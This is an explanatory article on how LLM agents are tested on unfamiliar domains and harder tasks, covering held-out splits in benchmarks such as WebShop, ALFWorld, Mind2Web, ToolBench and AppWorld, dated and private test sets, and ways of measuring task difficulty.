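# Testing LLM agents on new domains and harder tasks

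## What does "out of distribution" mean for an LLM agent?

Out-of-distribution testing measures how a trained system performs on tasks that differ in some stated way from those its developers trained or tuned it on. An LLM agent is a large language model that completes a task in several steps through tools or an interface. For example, it might read a web page, press a button, and read the next page, continuing until it finishes or runs out of steps. Developers usually describe an agent's ability by its score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with an automatic scoring rule, but a buyer wants to know how often the agent will succeed on a website, tool or kind of problem that the benchmark leaves out.

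A distribution here is the pool of tasks an evaluator samples from and how often each kind of task comes up. In-distribution test tasks come from the same pool as the training tasks, while out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks come from a different one. Most of the difficulty is in specifying what the OOD tasks differ from and by how much.

### A shopping agent as the example

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop out of 1.18 million products from amazon.com and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 orders for it. One order asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent can do two kinds of thing in this shop: type a query on the search page, or press a text button on any other page (a product title, a size, "Buy"). Pressing "Buy" ends the attempt. A program then compares the purchase with the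 attributes, options and price limit behind the order:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + [\text{price within limit}]}{\text{attributes} + \text{options} + 1}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the price is low enough and 0 otherwise, and the factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward for a product of the wrong type. The sneaker order has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole) and one option (the colour), so shoes that match everything except the colour earn 3/4. The success rate is the share of orders with a reward of exactly 1, so those shoes count as a failure.

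The environment consists of the pages, the buttons and the rules that link them. The harness is the software between the environment and the model. It turns pages into text, offers the permitted actions, stores the history and carries out the model's actions. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the same system into a language model and separate units for perception, memory and tools.

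The trained agent could move to another shop, such as eBay. It could stay in the same shop and get a harder order, with more requirements to satisfy and more products to compare. Or it could move to ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory where it has to run a multi-stage experiment with specialised tools and materials. Researchers have used "out of distribution" or "generalization" for all three kinds of change.

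Yao and colleagues tried the first move. Their agents did about as well on the live amazon.com and ebay.com as in the simulation, though their performance was modest. The best agent of 2022 completed 29% of the simulated orders, compared with 59% for human experts. The harness partly explains the transfer, because it presents new websites to the model in a familiar form. A translator program can convert live pages into the plain text format the agents trained on, and the agents keep the same two kinds of action.

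### In-domain tests, cross-domain tests and the gap

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, give the distinction a notation. Write $e_i$ for an environment and $\mathcal{T}_i$ for the set of tasks in it. For an in-domain test, the evaluator splits each task set into two parts that share nothing:

$$\mathcal{T}_i = \mathcal{T}_i^{\text{train}} \cup \mathcal{T}_i^{\text{val}}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_i^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{T}_i^{\text{val}} = \varnothing$$

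The agent trains on the first part and takes its test on the second. It meets new orders in the old shop. For a cross-domain test, which Liu and colleagues also call out-of-domain, the evaluator splits the list of environments instead:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{env}}^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{I}_{\text{env}}^{\text{eval}} = \varnothing$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is the set of environment indices $i$ on each side of the train/test split. For example, an agent might train in WebShop and be tested in ScienceWorld.

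The notation does not specify where one environment ends and the next begins. Liu and colleagues count a move from Amazon to eBay as in-domain because the task spaces are so similar. They reserve "cross-domain" for substantially different tools, states or goals, as in a move from shopping to mathematics. An evaluator who treats each website as its own environment could apply the same two formulas and report the eBay test as out of distribution. Both choices are valid, but the resulting headline figures are not directly comparable.

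The generalization gap puts a number on the difference between the two tests:

$$\text{gap} = S_{\text{ID}} - S_{\text{OOD}}$$

where $S$ is the success rate. An agent that completes 70% of new orders in its own shop and 45% in another has a gap of 25 percentage points. A close relative of this measure appears in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review of agents that learn from rewards: performance on the training levels minus performance on the test levels. The same review contains good reasons not to use the gap alone. An agent that fails everywhere has a gap of zero. The test tasks may also be easier or harder than the training tasks, and then the gap mixes difficulty with unfamiliarity. Suppose an agent scores 59% in WebShop and 59% somewhere that people nearly always succeed. It has no gap at all, yet it matches the human experts in one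 place and falls far behind people in the other.

Some studies report a different quantity that is easy to confuse with the gap. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the average *improvement* over the starting model in environments outside the training set. Suppose training raises an agent's success rate from 30% to 70% in the shop where it trained and from 40% to 45% in another shop. The agent has improved by 5 points in the other shop, but the gap has grown from −10 to 25 points.

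A success rate also hides how repeatable the successes are, since the same agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Liu and colleagues report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* do. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

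$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k$$

With *p* = 0.7 and five attempts, pass@5 is 99.8% and pass^5 is 16.8%. Evaluators average over many tasks, so both metrics also depend on how much the success rate varies between tasks. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 40% of the time on the rest, its pass@1 is again 70%, but its pass^5 is about 50%. Pass@k suits someone who can check every attempt and keep a good one, while pass^k suits someone who needs every attempt to succeed, such as a shopper who wants every order right.

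### A ladder of shifts

"Different from the training tasks" can mean anything from a new order to a new profession. The table sorts these shifts by how much of the task changes and compares each with the four dimensions that Zhang and colleagues propose: instruction, task, environment and domain.

| Shift | For the shopping agent | Dimension in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | Another order of a familiar kind, same shop | No separate dimension |
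| New wording | The same order in slang | Instruction |
| New task type | Returning a purchase instead of making one | Task |
| New website or tool | eBay instead of Amazon, or a renamed search function | Environment |
| New environment | A phone shopping app that the agent works by tapping on screenshots | Environment |
| New domain | Experiments in a laboratory | Domain |
| Harder task | An order with many more requirements | None |

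The survey's boundaries are loose in places. In its example of a task-level shift, an agent moves from e-commerce to search engines and knowledge sites, which the survey treats as one web environment. In its example of an environment-level shift, the agent moves from American Airlines' site to Delta's. A change of website therefore counts as a change of environment only in the second example. The meaning of "domain" also varies. Zhang and colleagues count going from buying products to booking hotels, which share skills such as filling in forms, as a change of domain, though it is a much smaller change than going from shopping to mathematics.

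Zhang and colleagues describe their four dimensions as increasingly difficult. That is a reasonable guess about the average case, but scores may not always follow that order. Similarity between environments can be a poor guide to how well training transfers between them. Liu and colleagues found that practice on an abstract box-pushing puzzle prepared agents for the laboratory better than practice in a realistic simulated household did.

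A task can become harder, as in the last row, without changing in any other way, but any of the other shifts can also make it harder. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses easy groups of tasks for training and hard groups for testing. The test tasks are therefore both harder and of a new type, and either change could cause a drop in the agent's score.

### Unseen by whom?

The definitions so far assume that the evaluator knows what is in the agent's training data. For frontier models, this is usually false because developers rarely disclose all of it.

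Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define "out of distribution" relative to a stage of training. Developers train a modern model in stages: pretraining on a vast body of text, then fine-tuning on instructions with example answers, then further training on, for instance, people's preferences between answers. Each stage *k* has its own distribution $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$, and an input is out of distribution *with respect to stage k* if it is unlikely under $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$, for example if its probability falls below a chosen threshold. A coding instruction in an unusual format may be likely under the pretraining distribution but unlikely under the instruction-tuning one. If the model then fails, it lacks practice at following that kind of instruction, and more knowledge about code will not help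 much.

Wang and colleagues also grade how much an outsider can know about the data distribution at each stage. A distribution is fully observable if a representative sample exists, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or a skewed subset, and unobservable if there is no sample at all. Pretraining data are often only partially observable or unobservable, especially for proprietary models.

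To be nearly certain that a model has not seen something in training, researchers can train one themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories, which should contain no typing errors, and then tested it on stories with typing errors. This is about as close as the field gets to guaranteeing that test data are unseen, but it was done with only a toy model. When training data are open, researchers can measure the overlap directly. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, compares test material with the training collections of open models and estimates that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least nine in ten of them, with 95% confidence. Outsiders cannot measure this for a model whose training data are secret.

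The shopping example has the same weakness. Yao and colleagues released their code and data in 2022, and the products came from public Amazon pages, so later web text used to train a language model may include some of both. An evaluator can usually defend only the claim that the test tasks were absent from the tuning data, or the claim that they were created after the model's training ended. Zhang and colleagues rely on the first claim and define generalizability relative to fine-tuning data alone. This claim is modest, but at least the developer can check it. The second claim is stronger, but a new task can still be a close copy of many old ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and then fail when the goals, the interaction protocol or some hidden assumption changes.

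Familiarity can also differ between agents that run on the same model. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has several agents gather experience in different places, such as the kitchens or bathrooms of a simulated house, and pool the reusable part in a shared memory. It counts an environment as unseen for an agent if that agent gathered no experience there before the test, even if another agent did. In the paper's illustration, the kettle's location stays in one agent's private memory, while the procedure of filling and then heating it can pass to the others. Whether this is a fair test of unseen environments depends on whether the test is of the single agent, for which the kitchen is new, or of the whole system, which already has experience there.

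### Older tests, and what agents add

These worries predate LLM agents. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images by following the original benchmark's procedure, and existing classifiers scored clearly lower on them. The WILDS benchmark (2021) gathered distribution shifts that occur in real use. Models trained on one of its domains were substantially less accurate on others, according to the summary in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). In reinforcement learning, the Procgen suite of video games (2020) tests agents on unseen levels. Each level is generated from a seed number, and under the standard protocol an agent trains on 200 fixed levels and then plays levels from the full range.

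Those tests held a lot constant. An image classifier gives one answer per picture. The formal framework in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lets the context change almost everything about a level, such as where the walls are, but not the set of actions. An LLM agent's set of actions can change when a company updates its software.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, sort shifts by which part of the interaction changes: the user's query, the available actions, the observations, or all of these at once in a new domain. These categories don't match the steps of the ladder, since a new website usually changes both actions and observations. The paper distinguishes three kinds of change to actions: a tool with a new name but the same function, a tool with a familiar name but new behaviour, and a set of tools that the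 operator has merged, split or made to depend on one another in a new order. One test replaces a tool's name with a random identifier, so the agent can learn what the tool does only from its documentation. In another, a tool that multiplied by 0.5 during training multiplies by 0.1 in the test, with the change stated in its description. For observations, a tool may return an empty result with no error message, and the agent has to notice that something went wrong.

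Lv and colleagues report that performance fell under such shifts, both for agents trained to imitate worked examples and for agents trained with rewards. They used one small model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on simple map look-ups and calculations, so the result is better evidence about the training methods than about the strongest current agents.

Longer tasks make these problems worse. A misread page enters the history that the model uses for every later action, so one early mistake can spoil the rest of the attempt. Liu and colleagues measured an average of about 34 steps per attempt in WebShop, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps. As a rough estimate, if every step must go right, lowering the success rate per step from 99% to 95% lowers the success rate for 34-step attempts from 71% to about 17%. This estimate ignores that real agents can go back and repair some mistakes.

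The shift can also happen during an attempt. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, object that many evaluations assume a "clean interface" with stable rules and reliable tools. In their grid game, the conditions change every 25 steps, the player jumps to another square every 50, and after 100 steps its movements become less reliable. What the agent learned in the first 20 steps may be wrong by step 30. The best of five models won half its games on the smallest grid. With 50 games per grid size, each success rate near that level has a standard error of about 7 points, so the reported changes in ranking between grid sizes may be largely noise. Successful attempts by the four stronger models averaged between 23 and 85 steps, so many of them probably ended before the change at step 100.

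## How are held-out splits built for agents?

To build a held-out split, an evaluator picks a unit, such as a task, room, website or tool, and keeps some of those units out of training. Passing the test then shows that the agent can handle a new unit of that kind. If the unit is too small, the test tasks will have near-copies among the training tasks, and the agent can pass by repeating what it did in training.

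### Twelve tasks, split three ways

Benchmark builders often create several tasks from one template, a sentence with a blank that they fill in different ways. VisualWebArena, a benchmark on three simulated websites, has 910 tasks from 233 templates, or about four tasks per template (Verma, Kaur et al., *AdaptAgent*, 2024). Here is a smaller, invented set with two tasks per template.

| Website | Template | Tasks |
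|---|---|---|
| Shop | Find the cheapest ___ | kettle; toaster |
| Shop | Return order number ___ | 1041; 2077 |
| Airline | Book a one-way flight to ___ | Oslo; Rome |
| Airline | Move booking ___ to a window seat | QX7; LM2 |
| Library | Renew the loan of ___ | *Emma*; *Dracula* |
| Library | Reserve ___ | *Ulysses*; *Middlemarch* |

Suppose the evaluator draws four of the twelve tasks at random for the test and trains the agent on the other eight. Each task has one twin from the same template, so a test task has an 8/11 chance of having its twin in the training set. On average, 2.9 of the four test tasks have a twin in training. Only 15 of the 495 possible draws (3%) keep every pair together.

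Now take an agent that passes any task whose twin it has practised and 30% of all other tasks. Its expected score on a random split is

$$\frac{8}{11}\cdot 100\% + \frac{3}{11}\cdot 30\% \approx 81\%$$

A split by template puts both tasks from a template in the training set or both in the test set. If the evaluator holds out the "Return order number" and "Reserve" templates, the same agent scores 30%. A split by website could hold out every task on the library site. This also keeps tasks from the same template together, but the agent may score below 30% because it has never seen the library's pages.

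In this example, splitting by website removes near-duplicate tasks from the test set only because no two sites share a task template. If the held-out site were a second shop, "Find the cheapest toaster" could appear there too, and the agent would be tested on a familiar task with new pages. An evaluator who wants both the tasks and the pages to be new has to check each.

### New rooms: ALFWorld

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built a simulated house in two matching versions, one in text and one in images. The agent gets a chore, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge, and has to find the apple, wash it and carry it there. The house has 120 rooms and six types of chore, and the training set has 3,553 tasks. A "seen" test of 140 tasks reuses the training rooms but changes the objects, for example to two blue pencils on a shelf instead of three red ones in a drawer.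 An "unseen" test of 134 tasks uses only rooms absent from training, with different furniture and layouts.

An agent that passes the unseen test can navigate an unfamiliar room, but it has practised every type of chore because all six are in the training set. The standard goals also come from templates. In the image version, Shridhar and colleagues' agent had a 19% success rate with template goals in the training rooms. The rate fell to 8% when the goals were in people's own words, and to 10% when the goals still came from templates but the rooms were new. New wording lowered success about as much as new rooms did, but the split by room does not test for it.

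Information from this split can also leak through the choice of agent. Shridhar and colleagues trained eight copies from different random starting points and picked the best by its score in the text version, separately for the seen and unseen tests. They therefore used the unseen rooms both to choose an agent and to test it. The effect can be considerable. If eight equally good agents each have a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, and their successes are independent, the best of them scores about 57% on average.

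By 2026, the unseen rooms were no longer very difficult for agents. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 94.1% of tasks in those rooms after simple fine-tuning, compared with 89.6% for a rule-based expert program. *NeSyPr* (2025) uses the same labels for a different split. Its 1,509 "seen" test tasks share their goals with training tasks, while its 1,369 "unseen" tasks are entirely new. An "ALFWorld unseen" score can therefore refer to new rooms in one paper and new goals in another.

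### New tasks, websites and domains: Mind2Web

For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people carrying out 2,350 tasks on real websites and split the recordings into a training set and three test sets. The first test set contains every task from two of the five top-level domains, Information and Service. The second contains every task from certain websites in the other three domains (Travel, Shopping and Entertainment). The third is a random fifth of the remaining tasks, which left 1,009 for training.

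| Test | What is new to the agent | Tasks | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | The task | 252 | 52.0% | 17.4% |
| Cross-website | The website | 177 | 38.9% | 16.2% |
| Cross-domain | The website and its domain | 912 | 39.6% | 18.6% |

The percentages are step success rates, which measure how often the agent picks the right page element and the right operation, given a correct history up to that point. The fine-tuned model completed only 3–5% of whole tasks, since a single wrong step fails the task.

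The fine-tuned model lost 13 points when the website was new and nothing further when the domain was new as well. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mostly from the variety of website designs and little from the subject matter. GPT-3.5, which had three examples in its prompt but no fine-tuning on the training tasks, did about equally well on all three tests. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes a similar pattern for an agent trained on other web data. Both results suggest that the tests are about equally hard and that the fine-tuned model's drop comes from unfamiliar sites rather than harder ones. GPT-4's results are slightly at odds with this, since its rate fell from 36.2% to 30.1% and then 26.4%, though on only 50 tasks per test.

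An agent that never saw the training set is therefore a useful control for any split. Whether a test is "cross-website" also depends on which training set the agent used. ScribeAgent's training set included none of the websites in Mind2Web, not even those in the cross-task test.

The cross-task test has the same weakness as the random split above. Verma and colleagues found that it overlaps with the training set and amended the test. They also list 174, 142 and 694 tasks for the three tests, fewer than Deng and colleagues do, so two papers that report a "Mind2Web cross-website" score may have used different tasks. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) keeps the same three headings but uses only a sample of the websites.

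Verma and colleagues then deliberately relaxed the split by giving their agents one or two human demonstrations from each new website or domain and testing them on the remaining tasks. This raised task success by 3.4 to 7.2 percentage points across Mind2Web and VisualWebArena. Passing under those rules shows that an agent can learn a site from a demonstration. A company could reasonably want this for its own software, but the result doesn't show that the agent could manage the site unaided.

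An agent can also be marked wrong for a valid action. Mind2Web compares an agent's actions with recordings, so an agent that takes a valid route nobody recorded gets no credit. *ScribeAgent* reports steps marked wrong because the agent clicked an element with the same function elsewhere on the page.

### New tools: ToolBench

Many agents act through APIs, which are documented commands that one program offers to others, such as a request for tomorrow's weather in a given city. The ToolBench benchmark contains 16,464 of them in 49 categories, according to *ToolOmni* (2026), all taken from an online marketplace called RapidAPI. Its creators describe three levels of generalization in *ToolLLM* (2023):

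- a new instruction for tools that are in the training data
- a new tool from a familiar category, such as a second weather service
- a new tool from a category that is absent from training, such as a sports service for an agent that trained on weather and shopping.

ToolBench has six tests. Instructions that need a single tool are tested at all three levels. Instructions that combine tools from one category are tested only at the first and third levels, because training already mixes tools within categories. Instructions that combine tools from a RapidAPI collection, which can span several categories, are tested only at the first level, so no test combines them with a new category.

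An agent that passes with a new tool has probably read and followed the documentation, unless the tool works almost exactly like an old one. Two weather services may both ask for a city and a date, for example, so an agent can call the second the same way it called the first. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) sorts the tools in a different benchmark, ToolHop, into groups of low, medium and high similarity, which are nearly equal in size. An agent trained only on correct examples of tool use favoured the high-similarity tools. A second agent, which had also learned to try tools out before using them, had its largest advantage on questions that needed a low-similarity tool. A single score for "unseen tools" averages over these cases, so it can rise or fall with the share of each type of tool in the test.

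The labels in the literature are coarser than that. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, sorts tool-use studies by whether the test contains new tasks, new tools, new environments or nothing new. It puts ToolLLM under new tools, a category that covers both the second weather service and the sports service.

### New applications: AppWorld

In AppWorld, an agent does everyday chores across nine simulated apps by writing code that calls their 457 APIs. *TabAgent* (2026) describes 750 tasks, three from each of 250 scenarios, divided into 105 for training, 60 for development, 168 for a normal test and 417 for a challenge test. *ExpHarness* (2026) counts 56 scenarios in the normal test and 139 in the challenge test. These are exactly a third of the task counts, so AppWorld evidently keeps all three tasks from a scenario in the same split. If the designers had instead put a random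 fifth of all tasks in a test set, about 96% of the test tasks would have shared a scenario with a task outside it.

The normal test measures whether an agent can handle new scenarios in familiar apps. The challenge test is meant to add unfamiliar apps. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), its tasks require Amazon and Gmail, which none of the other sets use. *ExpHarness* describes the challenge tasks as long and interlocking, and *TabAgent*'s statistics support that description. A challenge task involves an average of 2.0 apps and 10.5 different APIs, compared with 1.5 apps and 8.2 APIs for a normal task.

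The test therefore mixes new apps with harder tasks, and GPT-4o's scores give a rough idea of how much each matters. GPT-4o completed about 49% of normal tasks and 30% of challenge tasks, according to figures that the 2025 paper takes from AppWorld's creators. If nobody tuned this general-purpose model on AppWorld's training tasks, Amazon and Gmail were no newer to it than the other apps, so most of its 19-point drop probably comes from difficulty. A developer who tunes an agent on the training set and finds a 19-point gap would have little evidence that the new apps caused it.

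### How different should the held-out set be?

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. They checked 17 agent benchmarks against this rule.

| What the benchmark claims to measure | What it should hold out | Adequate holdouts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no shifts | New samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 | Jericho (text adventures) passes |
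| One task, with shifts | Samples that differ from training | 3 of 6 | WebShop passes, SWE-bench (software bugs) fails |
| Any task in a domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 | Mind2Web passes, ALFWorld fails |
| Any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 | GAIA (questions that need tools) fails |

The count is generous because Kapoor and colleagues included any benchmark that had the right kind of holdout or stated a plan to add one. Seven of the 17 benchmarks had neither a held-out set nor a plan for one. One of the seven was WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, where the top agent on the leaderboard used rules hard-coded for WebArena's specific tasks.

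The verdicts also depend on what each benchmark is meant to test, which Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess from how its paper presented it. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory, both test agents in surroundings that are absent from training. ScienceWorld passed because they judged that it covers one task, elementary science. ALFWorld failed because they judged that it covers a whole domain, household chores, and wanted some of the six chore types held out. SWE-bench failed although its test tasks come from code repositories that are absent from its training set; they suggested using repositories in languages other than Python. This verdict is strict, because anyone who counts a new website as out of distribution could make the same case for a new repository.

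These figures are from mid-2024, and several of the benchmarks have changed since. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to τ-bench, the customer service simulation that failed the audit, with an added telecom domain, and a successor to GAIA set in a mobile environment. New material is a holdout only if agent developers leave it out of their tuning. The survey compares eight benchmarks by their data, environment, interface, metric and safety rules, but not by what each one holds out.

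Two years after the audit, *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* raises the same objection to ALFWorld and extends it to ScienceWorld, which had passed the audit. In both benchmarks, the official test tasks come from the same groups as the training tasks (six chore types in ALFWorld, ten science topics in ScienceWorld), so they closely resemble the tasks the agent trained on.

### New splits from old benchmarks

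A benchmark whose official test has become too easy can still be useful if its tasks are split differently. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* does this with ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, using their task groups to build an easy-to-hard split. For example, an agent may learn to clean objects and then be tested on heating one, which takes an action it never practised.

The hard groups are absent from the fine-tuning data, but the agent's memory can contain examples of them. The agents in that study can look up records of earlier attempts, and the study assumes that a few records from the hard groups are available at test time. Passing with these records shows that an agent can learn from examples, as in Verma and colleagues' tests with demonstrations. Measuring how well the fine-tuning alone generalizes to the hard groups requires a run without the records.

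If a program generates the tasks, the evaluator can change one thing at a time. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses Reasoning-Gym, a collection of puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty, to train a model that writes small programs as tools. Training covers 13 kinds of puzzle, such as the Tower of Hanoi and conversion between number bases. One test uses the same 13 kinds at the hardest setting, which changes the difficulty but not the type of task. A model will pass this test if it wrote a correct general program, but not if it learned a fixed answer. Another test uses kinds of puzzle absent from training. The test furthest from training replaces the generated puzzles with questions about images from a separate benchmark. Generating tasks works well for puzzles with exact answers, but nobody has an equally convenient way to adjust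 the difficulty of tasks in a web shop.

The evaluator can also hold out whole environments. Papers on agent tuning call the environments used in training "held-in" and the others "held-out", which matches Liu and colleagues' division by environment index. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained on WebArena's six sites: a Reddit forum, GitLab, a shop, the shop's administration panel, Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. They had a large model, Gemini 3 Pro, invent 3,000 tasks on these sites and attempt them, then tuned smaller models on the 2,322 attempts that a judge model accepted.

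Their in-domain test has 381 WebArena tasks on the same sites, written by people who did not work on the training tasks. The main held-out test uses ServiceNow, business software that employees use to fill in forms, filter lists and order equipment. It has 330 test episodes of basic tasks and 185 longer tasks. The tuned models improved on the basic tasks, which Lù and Reddy note are structured like WebArena tasks, though the pages look different. A pass is evidence that general skills such as filling in forms carry over to a new site. The evaluation software, BrowserGym, gives all these benchmarks a common interface, so the test provides little evidence of how well an agent would do if it also had to learn a new set of actions.

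VisualWebArena's three sites are a Reddit forum, a classifieds site and a shop. The training sites also include a Reddit forum and a shop, so VisualWebArena is not "fully out-of-distribution", which is how Lù and Reddy describe all their benchmarks other than WebArena. ServiceNow is the better test of a new environment, though the model's pretraining data may have included text about it.

### Dated and secret test sets

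All the splits described so far require knowing what the model was trained on. When the training data are secret, an evaluator can use tasks created after training ended or tasks the developer has never had access to.

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live take the first route for coding agents by continually collecting recent problems from public code repositories. A task is a fair test of a model only if it is newer than the model's training data, so that the model cannot have memorized the solution in training. The model may still have seen much of the repository in training, because most of the code is usually much older than the problem. A dated split therefore offers new tasks in possibly familiar environments. Solutions can also leak during the test, because maintainers publish their fixes and an agent with web access might find them.

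The date rule makes scores hard to compare. Suppose one model's training data end in January and another's in May. In July, the evaluator can test the first model on tasks from February to June, but the second only on tasks from June. If the June tasks happen to be easier, the second model will look better than it is. The evaluator can test both models on only the June tasks, but one month's tasks may be too few for a precise score. The set of usable tasks also shrinks with each new model, because its training data may include tasks that were new to its predecessor.

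Yehudai and colleagues see a rise in what they call "live" benchmarks, because fixed ones "quickly become obsolete, saturated, and abandoned". They use the word broadly, to include successive versions of a function-calling leaderboard and the SWE-bench variants Verified and Pro. A new version may fix faulty scoring or add harder tasks, but only the task dates show whether any of its tasks are newer than the models it tests.

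Kapoor and colleagues advise benchmark builders to consider keeping the test set secret. This guards against a more direct form of cheating, in which a developer writes knowledge of the test into the agent's harness. They note that agent benchmarks are small, typically a few hundred tasks, so a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many of them. SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 coding tasks from 41 repositories, and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle games, both keep some of their tasks private.

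If an agent passes on a private set that really stayed private, it did not depend on knowing those exact tasks. The tasks may still closely resemble the public ones. If the owner wrote both sets from the same templates, the private set is equivalent to the random split above, except that its tasks are better protected from leaks.

The main drawback of a secret test set is that outsiders cannot check the scoring. Kapoor and colleagues found errors in published evaluations because they could read the logs. In one evaluation, a forum rejected an agent's post because of a posting limit, but the scorer still recorded a success. If the test set had been secret, only its owner could have caught this. Other researchers also cannot judge whether the tasks are clear or match the work a buyer has in mind.

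Private test sets also become less reliable with use. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the evaluator has to send it the tasks and trust the company not to keep them. Developers also learn something from each published score. A team that submits eight versions and advertises the best one repeats the selection problem from ALFWorld, even if it never sees the tasks.

Private tasks also go out of date as websites change their layout and software libraries change their commands. The owner has to update the tasks to keep testing agents on current conditions, but updates change the difficulty by an unknown amount, so the new scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. Repeating some old tasks alongside the new ones helps to measure the change, but the old tasks have had the most time to leak.

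## How is difficulty measured, and how are the buckets cut?

To test agents on harder tasks, evaluators measure the difficulty of each task, group tasks of similar difficulty into buckets, and report a success rate for each bucket. They mostly use five measures of difficulty. The table applies them to one WebShop order, with invented results.

| Measure | Result for the order | What the evaluator needs first |
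|---|---|---|
| Annotator's level | "Medium" | Someone to read the task |
| Skilled-human time | 6 minutes | People who complete the task |
| Structural count | 3 requirements, 12 pages to visit | A description or recording of a solution |
| Success rate of reference models | 5 of 10 models succeed | Runs by several models |
| Item response theory (IRT) | 0.4, on the same scale as the models' abilities | Runs by many models on many tasks |

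### Levels, times and counts

GAIA, the benchmark of questions that need tools, has three levels, which roughly follow the number of steps and tools in the annotators' own solutions. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 hand-checked software problems, has four bands based on annotators' estimates of how long an engineer who knows the code would need: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, and over 4 hours.

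Levels like these take little work to assign, but they record what a person expects to be hard, and agents may struggle with something else. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, has been labeled both by human judgment and by model performance. According to *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), its annotations class 30 tasks as hard. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) sorts 89 tasks with the same names by how long models took to solve them: 40 are easy (5 minutes or less on average), 27 are medium (5 to 15 minutes), and the other 22, including any that no model solved, are hard. The tasks "configure-git-webserver" and "bn-fit-modify" are hard by the annotations but easy by the models' times. The second measure is also flawed, because it averages only the successful runs. If only one run in twenty solved a task, but it took three minutes, the task would count as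 easy.

Timing people on a task takes more work than asking them to estimate its difficulty. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, pays professionals to attempt its tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these people know much less about the project than someone who works on it every day. A 2-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in 2 hours. SWE-bench Verified's bands assume an engineer who already knows the code, so one of its 1-hour problems could be longer on METR's scale.

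Human times are also noisy. In an analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody has been timed completing a task, METR relies on researchers' estimates, 80% of which are within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

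Counting steps, objects or applications requires no timing, and anyone can check the result. The previous section used such counts to show that AppWorld's challenge tasks are harder than its normal ones. But counts taken from a task's description can miss difficulty that comes from the page itself. A simple menu choice can be hard if the buttons are tiny and close together. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer interfaces, therefore separates the difficulty its designers intended from the difficulty of the finished page. A program replays a person's recorded solution in a browser and extracts 24 features, such as the target's size, the space around it and the number of layers on top of it.

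How well a count predicts difficulty varies a lot between datasets. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared several counts with question difficulty, which they estimated from the answers of thousands of language models. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 on the competition problems in MATH. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. These datasets consist of questions with written answers, so the figures may not carry over to agents, but they are a good reason to check a count against some agents' results before using it to define buckets.

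### Success rates and item response theory

The success rate of a group of reference models measures difficulty for models directly, but it depends on which models attempted the task. Suppose that only strong agents have tried task A, only weak agents have tried task B, and each group succeeded half the time. Both tasks have a success rate of 50%, although A is harder. It is common for some models not to have been tested on some tasks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) combined results from several agent benchmarks and had outcomes for only 51% of the pairs of model and task.

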